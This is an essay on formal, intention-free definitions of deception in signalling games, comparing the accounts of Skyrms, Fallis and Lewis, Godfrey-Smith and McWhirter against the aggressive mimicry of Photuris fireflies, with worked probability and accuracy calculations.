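# Fireflies, mimics and bluffing crustaceans as tests of formal definitions of deception

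## How deception is defined without intentions

Functional deception is deception in which a misleading signal or trait exists because of what it does for its bearer, whether or not anybody intends to mislead. Biologists apply the idea to animals, many of them with very simple nervous systems. Some predatory fireflies imitate the mating flashes of their prey, some butterflies mislead predators with their appearance, and fiddler crabs that have lost a claw frighten rivals with a weaker replacement. Philosophers have tried to define what such cases have in common, mostly with tools from game theory and probability. Their definitions conflict, sometimes even over the animals that prompted them. The conflict matters outside zoology too, because a definition that doesn't require intentions also covers senders whose intentions are absent or unknown, such as language models.

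### What the traditional definition leaves out

The traditional definition in philosophy is that one person deceives another if and only if she intentionally causes him to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that this rules out much of the deception that biologists find among animals. Fireflies and butterflies have evolved in ways that mislead other animals, but they do not form intentions about what those animals believe. Requiring a false belief is also too strict, for people as well as insects. A large bet in poker may fail to convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand and still create enough doubt that he folds. The bet has misled him by making his estimate of the bettor's hand less accurate, without giving him a false belief.

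A definition of deception that drops intention needs another way to distinguish deception from honest mistakes. Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, reports that on the traditional view, a person who inadvertently causes a false belief has misled someone without deceiving them. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, require every definition to distinguish deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near misinforms its group by mistake, but does not deceive it. Requiring intention excludes the fireflies, but removing that requirement may allow honest mistakes to count as deception.

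Most biologists resolve the dilemma by appealing to benefit. If misleading others benefits the sender, natural selection or learning reinforces the behavior, so the receivers' errors are not accidental. The benefit may also go to the sender's relatives, and so to its genes, rather than to the sender itself. Such a definition has two parts, an account of what misleading is and an account of what rules out accident, and critics may attack either one.

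### A signalling game with two states

Most of the formal work uses the signalling game, a model that the philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who writes with Fallis) introduced in 1969. The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees which of several possible states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. The signals have no meaning at first, and whatever they convey comes from how senders use them. In *Signals*, an early draft of his 2010 book of the same title, Skyrms (2008) stresses that the model also fits signallers that nobody could plausibly say have a mental life, such as bacteria.

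Suppose one monkey in a group can see whether a predator is near, and a predator is near one time in five. The monkey always gives an alarm call when there is a predator. It also calls one time in eight when there isn't one, and if the others run, it has the food to itself. The payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first.

| State | Receiver flees | Receiver stays |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
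| No predator | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a state once a signal has arrived. It takes the probability of the signal in that state, multiplies it by the prior probability of the state, and divides by the overall probability of the signal:

P(predator | call) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3

A call raises the probability of a predator from 0.2 to 2/3 and lowers the probability of no predator from 0.8 to 1/3. Silence lowers the probability of a predator to zero, because this sender always calls when one is near.

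Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains that a signal "changes" the probability of a state when that probability given the signal differs from the probability without it. The model doesn't require any event in the receiver's mind. The figure of 2/3 is how often a predator accompanies a call, which depends on the sender's habits. A calibrated receiver is one whose own probabilities match such frequencies. Fallis and Lewis assume throughout that the receiver makes the best response to what senders do, as if it knew their strategy. Evolution or learning could produce that response, and the assumption ensures that their examples of deception do not depend on an ignorant or irrational victim. In the monkey game, a calibrated receiver flees when it hears a call, since fleeing brings it 6.7 on average (10 × 2/3) and staying only 1.7 (5 × 1/3). A receiver that has not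 yet adjusted to a new deceptive use of the call may treat every call as a sure sign of a predator, so the same signal moves its probabilities much further.

### Skyrms: misinformation and the full-information baseline

In the 2010 book Skyrms builds deception out of misinformation. A signal carries misinformation if it moves probabilities in the wrong direction, which it can do by lowering the probability of the true state or by raising that of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends such misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Let s be the true state, s′ a false one, m the signal, a(m) the receiver's act on receiving m, and a\*(s) the act that would be best for the receiver if it knew s. With u_S and u_R for the payoffs of sender and receiver, the conditions are:

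- P(s | m) < P(s), or P(s′ | m) > P(s′) for some false state s′;
- u_S(s, a(m)) > u_S(s, a\*(s));
- u_R(s, a(m)) < u_R(s, a\*(s)).

The payoff conditions compare what each party gets with what it would get if the receiver knew the true state. Skyrms does not spell out this full-information baseline where he states the definition, but Fallis and Lewis take it to be how he measures benefit and cost. For example, a call made when no predator is present lowers the probability of the true state from 0.8 to 1/3. If the receiver knew the truth, it would stay and each party would get 5. Instead it flees, and the sender gets 10 while the receiver gets nothing, so the call meets all the conditions.

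Skyrms himself thought it mattered little whether the definition requires the receiver to lose out. Fallis and Lewis drop this condition for two reasons. People sometimes deceive one another out of kindness, as when they tell a white lie to spare someone upsetting news, and the receiver's loss does nothing to explain why a sender keeps sending a misleading signal.

### Fallis and Lewis: accuracy as a whole

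Skyrms's account of misinformation causes no problem when there are only two states, because lowering the probability of the true one raises the probability of the false one, but it does cause a problem with three. Fallis and Lewis describe a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a spectator turn over the third, which is empty. The spectator's probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and the probability that it hides the ball has risen, so the third cup has misinformed the spectator by Skyrms's condition. But she has ruled out a place where the ball is not, and it is hard to see how that could take her further from the truth.

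Oddly, a signal and a later signal that exactly undoes it can both count as misinformation. Suppose there are three possible states, each with a starting probability of 1/3, and the first is the true one. A signal that raises the first two to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5 counts as misinformation because it makes the second state, which is false, more probable. A later signal that restores the original probabilities also counts as misinformation because it makes the third state, which is also false, more probable.

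Fallis and Lewis conclude that one should check whether the whole set of probabilities has moved further from the truth. This requires a measure of inaccuracy, and two are in common use.

The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability of the true state:

L = −log₂ P(s)

Assigning the true state a probability of 1 gives an inaccuracy of 0, and assigning it 0.5 gives 1 bit. Inaccuracy has no upper limit. In the monkey game, when no predator is present, the call raises inaccuracy from −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, to −log₂ (1/3), or about 1.58 bits.

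The Brier rule takes every state into account. It gives the true state the value 1 and each false state the value 0, and adds up the squared differences between these values and the probabilities:

B = (P(s) − 1)² + the sum of P(s′)² over all false states s′

The Brier inaccuracy is (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.08 before the false call and (1/3 − 1)² + (2/3)², or about 0.89, afterwards. Accuracy therefore falls markedly under both the logarithmic and Brier rules. In the cup example, it rises under both. When the spectator sees that the third cup is empty, her logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 1.58 to 1 and her Brier inaccuracy from 0.67 to 0.5.

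The logarithmic and Brier rules can disagree when a signal leaves the probability of the true state unchanged but redistributes probability among the false ones. Suppose the second state is true and a signal moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0). The logarithmic inaccuracy stays at 1.58, but the Brier inaccuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.89 because the probability assigned to false states is now concentrated on one of them. Philosophers who work on the measurement of belief have not settled which rule is right. Fallis and Lewis take no side and choose examples on which all the proposed measures agree.

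The accuracy-based definition can now be put briefly. Let D(P, s) be the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities P when s is the true state, by whichever rule one prefers. A signal m that a sender sends in s is misleading if and only if

D(P after m, s) > D(P before m, s)

and it is deceptive if, in addition, the sender benefits in a way that makes it no accident that the sender sends it.

The words "no accident" replace Skyrms's full-information baseline, which Fallis and Lewis think measures the wrong thing. They construct a game in which, in one of the states, a sender has three signals, which earn it 4, 0 and 12. The signal that earns 4 misleads the receiver, and by Skyrms's baseline the sender profits from misleading, because full information would earn it 0. But the sender could earn 12 with a signal that changes no probabilities, and its average payoff in that state, given how often it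 sends each signal, is 4.5. Because the misleading signal earns less than this average, it declines under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a behaviour spreads if it earns more than the average and dwindles if it earns less. The sender's interests therefore don't explain why the signal is there. In another of their games, the baseline errs in the opposite direction. A misleading signal earns the sender 5 and its only other signal earns 2, so selection favours the misleading one, but it fails Skyrms's test because a fully informed receiver would have brought the sender 10.

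This criticism seems right, but Fallis and Lewis replace the baseline with a looser standard, as they acknowledge. A signal can be no accident because it belongs to an equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy, or because evolutionary dynamics make it more common. They don't give a complete list of the ways a signal can qualify. The false alarm call qualifies through evolutionary dynamics. When no predator is near, calling earns the sender 10 and silence earns 5. The average payoff is about 5.6, so the share of false calls grows.

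### Godfrey-Smith and McWhirter: how others use the signal

If the share of false calls does grow, receivers will eventually stop responding to calls in the same way, and Godfrey-Smith bases his definition on this idea. He separates the uses of a signal that keep senders and receivers behaving as they do from the non-maintaining uses, which would undermine that behaviour if they became more common. He counts the non-maintaining uses as deceptive. He gives no formula, but Fallis and Lewis do. Let a be the receivers' present response to signal m. Sending m in state s is a non-maintaining use if another act would serve receivers better than a at some higher value of P(m | s). In the monkey game, this happens once the sender calls on more than half of the occasions without a predator. The probability of a predator after a call then drops below 1/3, and receivers do better to stay and eat.

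This test is attractive because it needs no measure of accuracy and no baseline for benefit, but Fallis and Lewis argue that non-maintaining use is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. They describe a three-state game in which a signal lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9 and gives the sender its highest payoff. Receivers would keep responding the same way even if senders in that state always sent it, so a signal can mislead receivers to the sender's benefit without undermining their response. Another signal in the same game raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 7/9, yet its use is non-maintaining, because receivers would switch to a different act if senders used it in that state more than eight times in nine. This part of the argument is a little less secure. Receivers would switch because the signal had become too informative for the sender's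 good, which is hardly what Godfrey-Smith had in mind when he wrote of undermining. Fallis and Lewis reply that receivers would return to the act they would choose without a signal, but that may be a coincidence of the payoffs.

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, brings in the population of senders. Receivers adjust to the way senders on the whole use a signal, and an individual can exploit this by using it differently. As Fallis and Lewis report the definition, a sender G misuses signal m in state s if both of these hold:

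- P(s | m from G) > P(s | m from the population);
- P(s′ | m from the population) > P(s′ | m from G) for some false state s′.

McWhirter's two inequalities hold when someone who knew the sender G's own habits would give the true state a higher probability, and some false state a lower one, than someone who knows only how senders behave on average. The signal is then a misuse, and McWhirter counts it as deception if it also meets Skyrms's payoff conditions. Suppose that monkeys on average call on one in eight occasions when no predator is near, but one rogue calls on every occasion, predator or not. After a call, the probability that no predator is near is 1/3 judged by the group's habits and 0.8 judged by the rogue's, while the probability of a predator is 2/3 and 0.2 respectively. Both inequalities therefore hold when the rogue calls with no predator near. If every monkey calls falsely at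 the same one-in-eight rate, the two sides of each inequality are equal, so no call is a misuse, even though each false call still meets all of Skyrms's conditions.

McWhirter regards that as the correct result, because receivers in a uniform population have learned how senders use each message. Fallis and Lewis disagree, and they also hold that a signal can be misused without misleading anyone. Suppose that a signal from the population moves the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and that a rogue sends it in the first two states and never in the third. When the rogue sends it in the first state, both of McWhirter's inequalities hold, yet the receiver's probabilities have become more accurate. Artiga and Paternotte object that a mutation might strike part of a population all at once and cause it to misuse a signal. Under McWhirter's test, which needs only present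 behaviour, this would count as deception. They see it as closer to a collective error, because the misuse did not spread as a result of its effects. Their objection applies only if deception is thought to depend on history.

Under another group of definitions, based on false content, a signal or trait is deceptive if it conveys a false representation or has the function of producing one.

### How a test case works

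An animal can test a definition of deception when people already have a firm judgement, independent of the definition, about whether it deceives. The test is to describe and model the animal's behaviour, apply the definition to the model, and compare the result with that judgement. If they conflict, something must be revised, though not necessarily the definition. Artiga and Paternotte argue that, other things being equal, a definition should attribute deception where science and common sense do, since otherwise most researchers would be deeply confused about their own subject. But they allow a definition to exclude an agreed example if there is a reason for the exclusion and the theory gains enough elsewhere to make up for it.

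One of Skyrms's games has three equally probable states. In each of the first two, the receiver's best act gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2, while a compromise gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10. In the third state, their interests coincide. The sender does well to send the same signal in the first two states, which is called pooling, and a different signal in the third. After the pooled signal, the probabilities of the three states are (1/2, 1/2, 0), the receiver chooses the compromise, and all of Skyrms's conditions for deception hold. Neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy. Skyrms kept his definition and concluded from a variant of the game that universal deception can be stable, contrary to Kant's claim that it is impossible.

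Godfrey-Smith kept the judgement instead. The sender has told the receiver something true but less than it knows, and he writes that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, likewise holds that such signals only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, similarly objects to definitions that count useful but ambiguous information as deceptive. The judgement about the cups gives these critics good support, because the pooled signal changes the probabilities exactly as the empty cup does.

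Every definition in this debate conflicts with some judgement about what counts as deception. Fallis and Lewis admit that theirs gives at least one unwelcome verdict, which they accept because they think giving up the definition would be worse. How serious such a conflict is depends on how firm the judgement was and on whether the model describes the animal fairly: which states it distinguishes, how often senders send the signal in each, and whether receivers have had time to adjust. Field data seldom settle all of this, so the numbers in the worked examples that follow, like those for the monkeys, are illustrative unless a named study supplies them.

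## Photuris fireflies: a mating signal sent by a predator

In many firefly species, males and females find each other by flashing. A male gives the flash pattern of his species as he flies, and a perched female answers after a characteristic delay. If the answer is right, he flies towards her. Females of several species in the genus *Photuris* also answer males of other species, most often in the genus *Photinus*, and try to eat the ones that come close. Skyrms gave this as a clear example of deception. Fallis and Lewis would accept that it is not deception rather than give up their definition.

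### What the predators do

Naturalists knew that *Photuris* females ate other fireflies long before anyone saw how they caught them. Lloyd (1965) recounts in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* that people who kept a mixed catch of fireflies in one container overnight usually found one *Photuris* female in the morning and the remains of the others. Barber had earlier seen perched *Photuris* females answer courting *Photinus* males and wondered whether they were luring them. Lloyd came across the answer while studying the flash signals of *Photinus*. To find females, he walked about at night imitating the males with a pocket flashlight, and five times a *Photuris* responded.

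The females' replies matched the species of male that Lloyd was imitating. In Virginia, a *Photuris* female answered the flash of *Photinus ignitus* after 5.5 seconds, the delay that *ignitus* females use. At an Illinois site where *Photinus pyralis* was active, another answered after 2.2 seconds, the correct delay for that species. Two more, in Florida, gave the long single pulse of a third species. At another Florida site, Lloyd had tried various flashes but failed to attract males of a fourth species. A *Photuris* female there answered his flashlight with two long pulses after five seconds. When he copied her reply, several of the males came to it, though not all.

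Lloyd saw a capture in only one of the five observations. In that one, in April 1965, he watched a *Photuris* female for half an hour while twelve *Photinus* males of one species passed by. The males flashed in pairs of pulses. She usually gave a single flash about a second after the second pulse, as their own females do, but sometimes she also flashed after the first. All twelve males came at least part of the way towards her. One flew into a stream, two flew into the grass below her, and eight came within a metre before she stopped answering. She dimmed her flashes as the males got nearer. The twelfth landed about 7 cm away. After a couple more exchanges of flashes, Lloyd switched on his light and found her holding the male and chewing the shield behind his head.

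Lloyd did not identify these *Photuris* females to species because the classification of the genus was too confused, so he could not tell whether a single species imitated several kinds of prey. In 1975 he reported that one does. Females of *Photuris versicolor* caught males of four species whose females reply differently, and they adjusted their reply to the male that was flashing. They seldom answered more than ten males without catching one. This implies that their odds with each male were better than one in ten, because at those odds a female would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time. Biologists call this hunting aggressive mimicry. In *Occurrence of Aggressive Mimicry in Fireflies*, Lloyd (1984) counted ten species that had been seen doing it, and at least eleven species among the prey of *P. versicolor* alone.

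Other hunters succeed less often. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, followed *Photuris lugubris* as it hunted *Photinus palaciosi* in a forest in central Mexico. Nine of their 92 observations of hunting females (9.8%) ended in a capture. They did not mark the females, so some probably appear in the data more than once, and they acknowledge that they may have missed females that had already fed early in the evening. One female could also attract several males in a night, so the danger to each male was smaller than this rate per observation. For *P. versicolor*, they cite Lloyd's field records, in which the capture rate ranged from 4% to 54% depending on the prey.

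The signalling does seem to attract males. In 83 of the 92 observations, a female exchanged signals with at least one male, and the more exchanges she had, the more males came within 5 cm of her. But the males were wary, often hovering within a metre of a *Photuris* female for minutes and flashing without getting closer, whereas they approach females of their own species directly. When she moved towards them, they dropped out of reach.

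A predatory female can attract males with flashes without imitating anything. Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022) point out in *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* that she might use the same reply she gives to males of her own species, which would work if the prey were not choosy. They had not measured how closely the lures of *P. lugubris* resemble the replies of *Photinus* females. But they watched one female answer passing *Photinus* males while a male of her own species was courting her, and her signals to the two kinds of male were clearly different. Before they knew that a *Photuris* species lived at the site, they had also mistaken its females for *Photinus* females at least eleven times.

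A *Photuris* female that lures and eats a *Photinus* male gains a chemical defence as well as a meal. Eisner, Goetz and colleagues (1997), in *Firefly “femmes fatales” acquire defensive steroids (lucibufagins) from their firefly prey*, showed that females take up lucibufagins, the toxins that protect *Photinus* from its own predators. Discover's *Femmes Fatales Fireflies* describes Eisner's test with jumping spiders. The spiders ate *Photuris* females that had never eaten a *Photinus*, but immediately dropped those that had eaten one or that Eisner had fed lucibufagins. One male is enough to protect a female from spiders for life. Eisner's group also found tiny amounts of lucibufagin in some laboratory-reared *Photuris* that had never had access to *Photinus*, according to Silent Sparks' *Notes 7*, so the prey is not quite the only source. Some other fireflies make the toxins themselves.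 Smedley, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Source of Firefly Chemical Defenses*, fed *Pyractomena borealis* larvae cholesterol labelled with a heavy form of carbon and found the label in their lucibufagins.

These gains help explain why *Photuris* females keep answering *Photinus* males, and they meet the requirement in some definitions of deception that the sender benefit. But the benefit alone doesn't make luring deceptive. Lloyd and Wing reported in 1983 that *Photuris* females also attack other fireflies in flight, guided by the prey's own light. The predator gets the same food and toxins this way, but the attack isn't a deceptive signal because she sends no signal. If luring is deceptive, it must be because of how her reply affects the male.

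### A male who knows the odds

Suppose a *Photinus* male flashes at a patch of grass. The patch may hold a *Photinus* female, a hunting *Photuris* female, or neither. Both kinds of female always answer him, and they use the same flash. He gets no answer if the patch is empty. This is pooling, because the same signal is sent in two different states. The numbers in the table are invented for convenience.

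| State | Chance before any reply | Chance after a reply | Payoff to the male if he approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Photinus* female | 0.10 | 0.83 | 10 |
| *Photuris* female | 0.02 | 0.17 | −40 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

A reply comes from 12 patches in 100, ten with a mate and two with a predator, so the chance of a mate after a reply is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. A calibrated male's expected payoff from approaching is therefore (0.83 × 10) − (0.17 × 40), or about 1.7. Staying away brings him nothing, so he should approach even though one reply in six comes from a predator. This calculation treats every approach to a *Photuris* as fatal. If he escapes nine times in ten, as the field studies suggest he might, his expected loss from meeting one falls from 40 to 4 and the expected payoff from approaching rises to 7.7. The arrangement is an equilibrium because the *Photuris* female also does best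 by replying, since silence would bring her no males.

If the reply comes from a *Photuris*, it has raised the probability of a false state, the presence of a *Photinus* female, from 0.10 to 0.83. That is enough for misinformation in Skyrms's sense. The payoff conditions also hold, because a fully informed male would have stayed away and survived, leaving the *Photuris* without a meal. The reply is therefore deceptive on Skyrms's definition.

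However, his condition for misinformation is easy to meet. When a *Photinus* female replies, she raises the probability of a *Photuris* from 0.02 to 0.17. Since the *Photuris* state is false in this case, her honest reply is also misinformation. It doesn't count as deceptive, but only because a fully informed male would have flown to her anyway.

Under the accuracy-based definition, by contrast, the predator has not misled the male, regardless of what happens to him next, because her reply makes his beliefs about the patch more accurate. It raises the probabilities of the false state and the true state by the same factor, about eight. His inaccuracy falls from 5.64 bits to 2.58 by the logarithmic rule, and from 1.74 to 1.39 by the Brier rule.

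The result of Godfrey-Smith's test depends on what it means for a use of a signal to become more common. In Fallis and Lewis's formula for the test, senders in a given state send the signal more often. Hunting *Photuris* females in this model already answer every time, and males do well to keep approaching, so the reply does not count as a non-maintaining use. But the use could also become more common because there are more *Photuris* females. Once more than one reply in five comes from a *Photuris* female, a male does better to ignore all replies. The reply is therefore deceptive on this looser reading, which is closer to Godfrey-Smith's own words.

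The flash counts as deception more clearly under McWhirter's test, provided that both species are treated as one population of senders. Anyone who knew that the sender was a *Photuris* would put the chance of a *Photuris* at 1 rather than 0.17, and the chance of a mate at 0 rather than 0.83. This difference makes the flash a misuse of the signal, and it is deception because it also meets the payoff conditions. Every *Photinus* female misuses the signal too, since her replies always indicate a mate and the population's don't. Again, only the payoff conditions keep her replies from counting as deception. If the population consists only of hunting *Photuris* females, they all use the flash in the same way and there is no misuse.

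### The flash and the empty cup

Fallis and Lewis support their verdict by comparing the reply to the example of the three cups. Seeing that the third cup is empty raises the chances of the other two in the same proportion. Similarly, the reply rules out an empty patch but leaves the odds of mate to predator at five to one. They argue that if seeing an empty cup doesn't mislead the spectator, the reply doesn't mislead the male at equilibrium. If misleading is necessary for deception, then the reply is not deceptive.

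They consider and reject two ways to avoid this result. One is to count a signal as misleading even when it makes nobody's probabilities less accurate. But then a spectator who learns that the ball is not under the third cup may have been misled, which is hard to believe, and Skyrms would have no reason to speak of moving probabilities in the wrong direction.

The other way is to say that keeping someone from becoming better informed is enough for deception, even if he isn't misled. A *Photuris* does this, since she could have given a reply that identified her. Several writers have taken this view, including Fallis himself in 2015. Fallis and Lewis answer that most philosophers, including Kant and Skyrms, think misleading is necessary, and that merely preventing someone from learning more is keeping him in the dark rather than deceiving him. They agree that the flash seems deceptive, but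 they call the predator sneaky and deny that all sneaky behaviour is deception.

The appeal to what most philosophers think is weak here, because most of them formed their view with human liars in mind, and biologists treat these fireflies as a textbook case of deception. The argument from the cups is much stronger, but its scope is limited. Nobody chooses the third cup in order to send the spectator to the wrong one, so the example can test an account of misleading but is of little use for understanding deception. A reader may accept everything Fallis and Lewis say about the cup and still think that a predator deceives her prey when she withholds her identity so that they will approach her.

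### When the mimicry was new

Fallis and Lewis think that the flash was deceptive at first. When *Photuris* females first began to answer *Photinus* males, a reply made it much more likely that the sender was a mate and less likely that it was a predator. A male with the same starting probabilities as before, who responds to replies as if only one *Photuris* in a hundred gave them, would assign 0.998 to a mate and 0.002 to a predator after a reply. If the sender is a *Photuris*, the true state has become ten times less probable for him. His inaccuracy rises from 5.64 bits to 8.97 by the logarithmic rule and from 1.74 to 1.99 by the Brier rule, and he expects 9.9 from an approach that will kill him. The reply therefore meets every condition of both the accuracy-based definition and Skyrms's.

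The verdict depends on how often *Photuris* females reply, as well as on whether males have adapted to the mimicry. If only one *Photuris* in a hundred replied, a calibrated male would have the same probabilities as a male that had not adapted. He would be right about the frequencies and still be misled on the rare occasion when the reply came from a predator, so adaptation need not end the deception.

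Let q be the chance that a *Photuris* female in the patch replies. For a calibrated male,

P(*Photuris* | reply) = 0.02q / (0.10 + 0.02q)

This is greater than the starting value of 0.02 once q exceeds about 0.10. Under the logarithmic rule, a *Photuris* reply therefore stops misleading calibrated males once just over one in ten *Photuris* females give it, but under the Brier rule it misleads them until q reaches about 0.35.

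The value of q depends on how the state is defined. Maquitico and colleagues (2022) describe work by Nelson, Carlson and Copeland, who found that virgin females of *P. versicolor* respond almost exclusively to the flashes of their own males, while mated females respond to the flashes of their prey. q is close to 1 if the state is the presence of a hunting *Photuris*, but it may be much lower if the state is the presence of any *Photuris* female and many are still unmated. The same flash could then be misleading under one definition of the state and not under the other.

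The males in Mexico don't behave like the naive male, who would fly straight in, or quite like the calibrated male of the table. They hesitate in front of *Photuris* females but not in front of their own, so they must be detecting some difference, and to that extent the two kinds of female are not sending the same signal. This difference probably doesn't support the charge of deception, though. Suppose that something looks wrong to the male in half of all *Photuris* replies and in one *Photinus* reply in twenty. When a reply looks wrong, the chance of a predator is 0.67 and he should leave. When a *Photuris* reply looks right, the chance is still 0.095, nearly five times what it was before she answered. By either rule, even the males she fools have become better informed about her.

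### Davis's objection and the replies to it

A blog post by Davis (2020), *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, disputes this conclusion. In Davis's invented example of a predator and its prey, a patch of forest has a 1/3 chance of holding a mate, a 1/6 chance of holding a predator and a 1/2 chance of holding nothing. When the first predator copies the mating flash, prey that see it lower their probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0. Once the prey have adapted, they respond to a flash by assigning a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator, so they no longer update in the wrong direction. Davis asks whether the flash has really stopped being deceptive because the prey have learned to expect mimics, and compares the idea to a business executive's excuse that a lie is hardly a lie if everybody knows about it.

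Davis thinks that Fallis and Lewis accept the odd verdict to keep their definition tidy. He cares less about the word "deceptive" than about an asymmetry between the two senders that the probabilities leave out. We call the flash a mating signal that predators exploit, not a signal for "mate or predator, two to one", even though the second phrase describes the information better. In his view, the predator's use of the flash is still optimised to make the signallers' shared map inaccurate. He borrows an explanation from Skyrms and Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the cases where sender and receiver have a common interest. On that account, the predator's flash would be false.

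A *Photuris* female gets her meal because the male approaches, and at equilibrium he approaches with better information than he had before. "Optimised for inaccuracy" is therefore not quite right as a description of the selection involved. One commenter on the post similarly argues that selection acts on the prey's behaviour, and on its beliefs only so far as they guide that behaviour.

Another commenter proposes measuring whether a signal moves the prey's estimate of how well an approach will turn out closer to the truth or further from it, regardless of how the prey's separate probabilities change. In the *Photinus* model, the male's expected payoff from flying to the patch is 0.2 before the reply and 1.7 after it. If a *Photuris* is there, the actual payoff is −40, so the reply has moved his estimate further from the truth. If a *Photinus* female sent the reply, the actual payoff is 10,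 and his estimate has moved closer.

The commenter also gives an example without fireflies. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and asks a witness who knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest want to hinder the search. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says it is in the south. The seeker, who knows the proportion of helpful witnesses, raises the probability of south from 1/4 to 2/3 and of north from 1/4 to 1/3. The seeker then heads south, away from the object, even though their estimate is now more accurate by the logarithmic rule. By the Brier rule it is less accurate, with inaccuracy rising from 0.75 to 0.89. It would be strange to deny that the hostile witness has deceived the seeker.

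A third comment describes a population in which 49% of people are good and tell the truth, 49% are evil and tell the truth, and 2% are evil and lie. If you ask a stranger who is one of the liars, "Are you good?", the stranger says yes. Your probability that the stranger is a liar then rises from 0.02 to 0.04, which moves you towards the truth. But your probability that the stranger is evil falls from 0.51 to 0.04, and that is the probability you care about when choosing friends.

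The firefly case can be redescribed in the same way. If the only states are a mate in the patch or no mate, a *Photuris* reply lowers the probability of the true state, no mate, from 0.90 to 0.17, so it is misleading by any rule. If the states are a predator or no predator, the reply raises the probability of the true state, a predator, from 0.02 to 0.17, so it is informative by any rule. The table above used three states because the male's payoff differs in all three, which seems a fair reason, though other choices are possible.

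Both proposals, using the expected value of a single act and merging states, can make the empty cup misleading again. Suppose that the ball is under the second cup and that the spectator wins a prize for finding it. When she sees that the third cup is empty, her estimate of what she would gain by choosing the first cup rises from a third of the prize to half of it, though she would actually gain nothing. If the only states are "under the first cup" and "not under the first cup", the probability of the true one falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A defender of either proposal would therefore need a principled reason for picking one act or one way of merging states. For the firefly, the obvious reason is that the predator feeds on males who make that particular mistake, but then the definition depends on why the signal exists as well as on accuracy.

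A different reply to the example of the evil liars is that calling 2% of the population liars already assumes that "I am good" means something apart from what it indicates about the speaker. Another commenter takes Davis's main point to be that one cannot assume this while also treating meaning as a matter of probabilities.

### Where the choice of rule decides the verdict

Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the logarithmic and Brier rules because, they say, nothing in their paper depends on the choice. That is true of the cups, which start out equally probable. They give no figures for the firefly, so the calculation below is not theirs. It changes the *Photinus* model only by making mates much more common, with starting probabilities of 0.50 for a *Photinus* female, 0.02 for a *Photuris* and 0.48 for neither.

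After a reply, a calibrated male's probabilities are 0.962, 0.038 and 0. If the sender is a *Photuris*, the true state has again become more probable, and logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 5.64 bits to 4.70. The Brier scores are:

- before the reply: 0.50² + (0.02 − 1)² + 0.48² = 1.44;
- after the reply: 0.962² + (0.038 − 1)² + 0² = 1.85.

By the Brier rule, the male is now less accurate, so the flash misleads him, and because the sender benefits, it is deceptive. This is true even though he is perfectly calibrated and the reply only rules out an empty patch. Before the reply, he split the probability he gave to false states almost evenly between a mate and an empty patch. Afterwards he gives all of it to a mate, and this concentration raises his Brier score more than the gain of about two percentage points for the true state lowers it. The evil liars example has almost the same numbers,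 and its Brier score also rises from 1.44 to 1.85.

If the starting chance of a *Photuris* is 0.02, the verdict switches when the starting chance of a *Photinus* female passes about 0.18. If predators are ten times rarer, this threshold is about 0.06. No published field study reports these chances. Lloyd could search for an hour or two and find one *Photinus* female or none, so the chance of one in any single patch of grass is probably low at many sites. Predators may also be very scarce, which would lower the threshold.

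Fallis and Lewis had already found reversals of this kind. Their 2016 paper, *The Brier Rule Is Not a Good Measure of Epistemic Utility*, showed that accuracy can fall under the rule when evidence eliminates a false hypothesis without changing the relative probabilities of the others. They took this to be a fault in the rule. If they are right, the flash of a *Photuris* is not deceptive at equilibrium however common mates are, but they can no longer claim that this verdict is independent of the dispute over accuracy. Other philosophers, including Joyce and Pettigrew, defend the Brier rule. Anyone who agrees with them and keeps the accuracy-based definition must say that the same flash from the same *Photuris* female deceives calibrated males where *Photinus* females are plentiful but not where they are scarce.

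## Whether the firefly's flash says something false

In 2019, Fallis and Lewis accepted that a *Photuris* who answers a calibrated male does not deceive him. They had changed their view by 2021, when their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* called mimicry a prototypical example of animal deception and set out to explain how it misleads. They grant that what the male learns is true, since he is dealing with either a mate or a mimic. Their explanation relies on the signal's propositional content, the statement about the world that it conveys, which can be true or false. If the flash means "a *Photinus* female is here", a *Photuris* who sends it sends a false signal, however well the male knows the odds.

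That answer depends on a theory of meaning under which the flash does mean this. Fireflies don't define their signals, so the meaning has to come from how they use the flash, and *Photuris* females use it too.

### A message that is always true

In his 2010 book, Skyrms calculates a signal's content by dividing each state's probability after the signal by its probability before, then taking the base-2 logarithm. In the *Photinus* example, a reply multiplies the probabilities of a mate and of a hunting *Photuris* by 8.33 and reduces that of an empty patch to zero, giving (3.06, 3.06, −∞). Skyrms then uses "or" to join the states that the signal has not ruled out. The flash therefore means "a *Photinus* female or a *Photuris* is here", which is true whichever of them sends it.

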